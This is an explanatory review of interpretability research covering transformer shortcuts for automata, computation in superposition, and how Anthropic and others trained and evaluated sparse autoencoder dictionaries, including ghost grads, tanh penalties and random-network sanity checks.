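*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how transformers can simulate finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for how each input changes the state. A light switch is a simple example. A network can combine neighbouring inputs instead of following the switch's state through a long series of presses. Two presses amount to no change, and a press followed by a pause amounts to one press. Each round of combining halves the list, so 64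 inputs take six rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which the update mistakenly gives as the logarithm of the number of states. Many automata need only a constant depth. For the switch, one layer can count the presses and check whether the total is odd.

Ordinary training found such shortcuts, though they were brittle and worked poorly on inputs of unfamiliar lengths. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a similar result for a task that repeats a lookup $k$ times, each time finding an earlier occurrence of a token and reading what came next. A transformer can do this with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, so six layers are enough for 16 lookups. If an unproved conjecture holds, the depth has to grow at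 about this rate unless the network is very wide.

Neither theorem explains the Othello model. The general construction for automata needs a network whose width grows with the number of states, and 64 squares with three possible contents give up to $3^{64}$ boards. The model presumably exploits something particular to the game. The intermediate results of a shortcut can describe the combined effect of several inputs rather than the state at any moment, so a researcher labeling features could miss them by looking only for features of the board after each move. The reviewers wanted researchers to apply dictionaries to models trained on automata and to search for the shortcuts that Othello models learn.

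### How much can a layer compute in superposition?

Elhage and colleagues had shown how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. In *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and Vaintrob (2024) asked how a layer could compute with features stored this way. Their test problem is to compute the AND of every pair of features from a large set of yes-or-no features, only a few of which are true at once. A single neuron can compute one AND as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, so the obvious solution for 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons, one for each pair.

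They instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are true. They read the AND of features A and B by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are 100 of these neurons. If A and B are both true, all 100 fire and the average is at least 1. If only A and another feature C are true, only the neurons also connected to C fire, perhaps 5 of them, and the average is 0.05. The same neurons are used for an enormous number of pairs, and the errors stay small as long as few features are true.

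A version of this works when the inputs are themselves in superposition, because random directions in a large space barely overlap. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions is a sum of $d$ terms, each about $1/d$ in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Such a sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms, which gives

$$\sqrt{d} \times \frac{1}{d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

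or 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. When $k$ other features are active at equal strength, their interference adds up to around $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 100 features active in 10,000 dimensions, that is 0.1. With 60 to 100 active in the 128 dimensions of the Othello model, it would be 0.7 to 0.9, almost as large as a real signal (though the Othello directions aren't random).

In the theory, the reading for an absent feature is close to zero, so rounding removes the error. The reviewers thought a threshold might therefore suit dictionary learning better than a ReLU, which hides even very large negative interference by setting it to zero. A one-sided threshold also hides negative interference, so its practical advantage is in handling small positive interference. To remove a false reading of 0.1, a ReLU needs a bias of −0.1, which also lowers a true reading from 1 to 0.9. A threshold removes the 0.1 without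 changing the 1. SAE designers later widely adopted threshold activations. Thresholds may also help the network itself. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), layers of width $d$ can emulate logical circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$ with approximate linear readings, and nearly $d^2$ if they apply a threshold after each stage.

Anthropic's reviewers noted that these constructions come close to the limit set by the number of parameters, and thought transformers might therefore learn something like them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, by Adler and Shavit, has since proved that for a broad class of problems, computing $m$ features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons and $m \log m$ parameters. At realistic sizes, though, the savings can vanish. The number of neurons in the AND construction grows with the eighth power of a logarithm,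 a factor that Shi and colleagues put at 25 billion for a million features. Allowing an error of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, which brings the total above the 500 billion neurons of the obvious solution.

The theory also implies that being able to read a property from a model's activations doesn't show that the model learned it or uses it. A follow-up paper, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), proved that the AND of any pair of sparse inputs can be read from a sufficiently wide layer with *random* weights. The reviewers had made a related point about XOR ("one or the other but not both"), which equals $x + y - 2(x \wedge y)$ and so can be read whenever the AND can.

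Whether training produces such solutions is still unsettled, even in toy models. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the AND problem and found dense circuits, and *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes that learned solutions need not use the mechanism in the theory. A different toy network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its advantage to accidental mixing of the inputs, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. In a reply a month later, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), training on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes much more heavily, led the network to learn all 100 functions about equally well. The best solution without superposition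 had a loss about 26 times higher. So a small network can probably learn to compute in superposition, but whether it does seems to depend on the training loss.

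## Why did the team withdraw its training advice, and how did it judge a dictionary?

In March, the team withdrew some of its training advice because, it said, the techniques no longer made a meaningful difference. Notices on Anthropic's January and February editions list these techniques as ghost grads, a setting called beta1, and pruning. The team had been choosing techniques mainly by whether they lowered the training loss, but it had recently seen bad features despite good numbers.

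### Keeping features alive

Ghost grads and the beta1 setting were both meant to reduce dead features, which waste computing power. The L1 penalty pushes an activation down whenever the feature fires. If the feature has a useful direction, the reconstruction error counteracts this. Otherwise, the feature fires less and less until it stops. ReLU then outputs zero on every input, and small changes to the feature's weights leave the output at zero, so the gradient provides no information about how to revive the feature.

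When Neel Nanda replicated *Towards Monosemanticity*, he noticed that the features that hardly ever fired had almost identical detectors, and he couldn't work out what they detected. In February, Templeton, Batson and Henighan at Anthropic concluded that these features detected nothing in particular. The SAEs subtracted a fixed vector from every input, so neurons that were only ever weakly active gave the encoder a nearly constant value. A weight on a constant works like a bias, and during training those weights had become a second way to switch the features off.

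The periodic resets in *Towards Monosemanticity*, known as resampling, gave dead features new weights aimed at inputs that the live features rebuilt badly. Ghost grads, which Jermyn and Templeton introduced in January 2024, instead give dead features a gradient at every step:

1. Run the SAE as usual and record the error, $x - \hat{x}$.
2. Run it again using only the dead features (those silent for two million tokens), with an exponential function in place of ReLU.
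3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the error, and measure how far it is from the error.
4. Rescale this extra loss to match the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

The exponential function gives dead features a gradient. If a dead feature's match plus bias is −2, ReLU gives 0 with a slope of 0, while the exponential gives 0.135 with a slope of 0.135. Training can then turn the feature towards whatever the live features miss. Anthropic reported that this method left very few dead features, and often none. It roughly doubled the computation, which could still be worthwhile when the alternative was losing more than half the dictionary.

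A month later, Conerly reported that a bug had made the code treat every feature as dead at the start of training. The training loss was better with the bug than without it. Ghost grads had also made little difference in larger models, although they helped a lot in one-layer models.

In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), Senthooran Rajamanoharan described a likely explanation for the helpful bug. In his tests, ghost grads kept features alive but usually gave a worse trade-off between L0 and the model's performance than resampling did. The push on each dead feature was inversely proportional to the number of dead features, so a single dead feature would get 10,000 times as large a push as each of 10,000 dead features would. Multiplying the extra loss by the fraction of dead features made ghost grads about as good as resampling in models of up to 2.8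 billion parameters. With this fix, treating every feature as dead at the start no longer helped. Rajamanoharan suspected that the bug had helped by spreading the push over more features.

Beta1 belongs to Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. Adam follows a running average of recent gradients:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the latest gradient. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a gradient still has about 35% of its original weight ten steps later, while with $\beta_1 = 0$ only the latest gradient counts. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), setting $\beta_1$ to zero had reduced the number of dead features in larger SAEs. This may be because the running average keeps pushing a feature down for a while after the feature has stopped activating.

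Google DeepMind made zero the default after finding that it usually helped and never hurt compared with 0.99. It saw no benefit from two other February suggestions, which were to let decoder columns be shorter than one and to stop subtracting the decoder bias from the input.

Pruning generally means deleting the parts of a network that contribute little. In the March note, Anthropic explained that other changes, including bug fixes, had since lowered the training loss, and that pruning and the other old techniques added nothing meaningful on top of them. It didn't claim that the techniques had never worked.

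### The April recipe and after

The team published its new training setup in April 2024. Anthropic considered the most important change to be in the sparsity penalty, which now included the length of each feature's decoder column:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \,\lVert W_{d,i} \rVert_2$$

Doubling a column's length and halving the feature's activation changes neither the reconstruction nor this penalty, so the team no longer had to fix the lengths at one. The team also started $\lambda$ at zero and raised it over the first 5% of steps, which presumably gave features time to develop useful directions before the penalty took full effect. It set beta1 back to 0.9. Fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end, so the team used neither ghost grads nor resampling. It had not tested every change separately, and we can't tell from the recipe which one made ghost grads unnecessary.

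The low death rate did not last. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues used this recipe to train three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Features in dictionary | Dead | Alive, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many live features. Some of the "dead" features may be rare. The team counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a feature for something that comes up once in 50 million tokens would usually be counted as dead. Templeton and colleagues still expected that better training could reduce the number of dead features.

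By January 2025, Anthropic had replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold for each feature. The March reviewers had suggested a threshold activation of this kind. Anthropic had also added a small loss on features that don't fire, which it found "extremely helpful in reducing dead features". This loss serves a similar purpose to ghost grads but is simpler, because it pushes inactive features towards their thresholds without aiming them at the remaining error. The team also set the initial biases so that about 10,000 features would fire on each input at the start of training.

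Outside Anthropic, a close relative of ghost grads became standard. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an extra loss that makes the most promising dead features, typically 512 of them, predict the reconstruction error. This adds only about 10% to the computation. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that all the major public recipes its authors know of include this loss or an equivalent. Without it, 54–69% of features in a standard SAE died in their experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. With it, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026) recorded at most 3 dead features out of 16,384. The March withdrawal is therefore best read as applying to Anthropic's own setup that spring. Someone training an SAE with a different recipe may well need a loss of this kind.

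### When better numbers came with worse features

The team did all of this tuning to lower the loss. In the April note, they conceded that the work "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective", although the team already knew how much that could matter.

In February, Jermyn, Templeton, Batson and Bricken had described an attempt to stop the L1 penalty from shrinking activations. They replaced it with

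$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx)$$

where $x$ is a feature's activation. Near zero, this curve has slope $A$ and discourages weak activations much as L1 does. It then flattens out. At $x = 3/B$ the slope is about 1% of $A$, so a strongly active feature has almost no incentive to shrink.

The new SAEs did better by the usual measures, preserving more of the model's performance at a given L0, often by a wide margin. But Anthropic's researchers found the features much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that fired very often, in some cases on more than 10% of tokens. Adjusting the penalty's parameters and the SAE's design didn't fix it, and they put the idea aside.

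L0 couldn't have revealed the problem, because it is only the average number of features active per token. Suppose two dictionaries have 100,000 features each. In the first, every feature fires on 0.05% of tokens, which gives an L0 of 50. In the second, 200 features each fire on 15% of tokens and the rest each fire on 0.02%, which also gives an L0 of about 50. On a typical token, more than half of the second dictionary's active features come from those 200.

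### The case for looking

Olah and Jermyn's March essay used the tanh episode as a warning from their own team's work. They compared such failures to Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different when plotted. A researcher can measure a number carefully, with error bars, without showing that it tracks the property of interest. In a mature field, other people have usually checked this already, but interpretability has no established set of trusted measures. Olah and Jermyn noted that researchers still dispute even the idea of a feature.

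The essay also argues that a single number is good for choosing between known hypotheses but bad for finding new ones. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and no statistic for comparing the listed sources would have revealed the missing one. Researchers in a young science therefore tend to begin with qualitative discoveries, such as cells or an element's spectral lines, and learn later what to count.

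Olah and Jermyn's main test for telling a discovery from an illusion is what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it must come from the thing under study and not from noise, the instrument or some other source. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells pass this test because a flaw in a lens can blur an image but can't produce rows of little compartments. The essay's example from neural networks is InceptionV1, an image-recognition model in which the weights between curve-detecting neurons form a pattern too intricate to be chance. Evidence this strong is still valid if it was cherry-picked, since Hooke's cells would be real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first.

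That argument works for claims that something exists, but people often want to know how common something is in a dictionary. One convincing basketball feature doesn't show whether most of the dictionary's features are like it. To find that out, researchers need a random sample, like the features and neurons Jermyn rated blind for *Towards Monosemanticity*.

A real structure may also be unimportant. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how structures form during training, gives the example of neurons that each respond to one output class. These neurons once looked like a promising route to interpretability but turned out to be a side effect of training.

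Olah and Jermyn anticipate part of this in their essay. They write that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research" and warn about saliency maps, which are images meant to show which parts of a picture influenced a network. Some of these maps look impressively structured mainly because the original picture was structured. In such cases, Olah and Jermyn ask for another argument or experiment before anyone attributes the structure to the network.

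### Measuring interpretability directly

In August 2024, Anthropic described two tests that use Claude to judge features. In the contrastive test, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The researchers find a feature that only one of the sentences activates. Claude then sees other passages that activate the feature and guesses which sentence activated it. This catches, for example, a "flower" feature that activates on a description of one flower but not another. In the sorting test, Claude sees passages that activate one feature and passages that activate another, then guesses which feature a new passage activates.

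These tests come closer to what the team cared about than L0 does, but the team chose them in a slightly circular way. It kept the scores that improved as the training loss fell, because in its earlier experience lower loss had gone with better features. This seems reasonable within one type of SAE, but less so for comparing different types, which is where the tanh penalty had gone wrong.

The team then compared six SAE variants, including tanh. The newer designs beat the plain SAE, but the tests showed no clear differences among them. The tanh SAEs no longer had the old problem. They had about as many frequently firing features as the other variants, and those features were about as interpretable. The team's best guess was that the April recipe had fixed the problem, but it ran no experiments to check. The January 2025 recipe included both a tanh penalty and JumpReLU.

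The February diagnosis may also have needed revising. In April 2025, Anthropic looked at the ten features that fired most often in a 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder and found plausible meanings for six, many of them related to punctuation or grammar. The team had often assumed that features that fire so frequently were noise. The transcoder is a different kind of network from the tanh SAEs, so this result doesn't show that the earlier features were interpretable.

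The return of tanh shows that the penalty was not bad in itself and that, as with ghost grads, how well a technique works can depend on the rest of the training setup. It doesn't show that the original scores were right. The February SAEs scored well, but when the researchers looked at the features, they found them hard to interpret.

Other groups have built more specific tests. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) proposes judging SAEs by how they handle words with several meanings. In its experiments, a loss modelled on ghost grads reduced the number of dead features and improved scores on this test.

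### Structure without learning

An untrained network poses an obvious challenge to the signal of structure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores on this task overlapped between the trained and random versions.

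A control suggests that single-token features raised the scores, as they had for the scrambled model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that an SAE could no longer learn a feature for a given word. The scores fell to near chance, so the structure comes from the text.

Olah and Jermyn's condition about saliency maps covers this case. Text is a second source of structure, so a feature that fires consistently on one word can't count as evidence about what the network learned. Better evidence would be something that text and a random network can't produce, and Heap and colleagues found a candidate. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract meanings, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The automated scores didn't reflect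 this difference, which supports the essay's case for distrusting summary statistics.

But the reply implies that structure is weaker evidence on its own than the example of Hooke's cells suggests. It's hard to know in advance what a random network can produce, so someone has to run one, and the judgment then depends heavily on that control experiment.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised a harder problem by using trained language models and restricting the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, while ordinary ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing facts in the model, they scored 0.73 and ordinary ones 0.72. Inspecting the features didn't reveal the restriction either. One feature responded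 to expressions about future events and deadlines, a more complex pattern than a single word.

The restriction still left these features plenty of room to turn towards something meaningful. A direction with similarity 0.8 to its starting point can also have similarity 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of around 0.02. When the researchers froze the directions, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell to about 0.6. A meaningful feature from a restricted SAE may reflect something real in the trained model, but it can't establish that the model uses this particular direction as one of its own units.

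A dictionary is easier to judge when the true features are known in advance. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Four current SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so the SAEs missed almost all the rare ones despite explaining most of the variance. In the same month, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) introduced a larger benchmark of this kind, with more realistic artificial data. These tests can show that an SAE fails even when the superposition hypothesis is true by construction, but not whether a real language model's activations are built that way.
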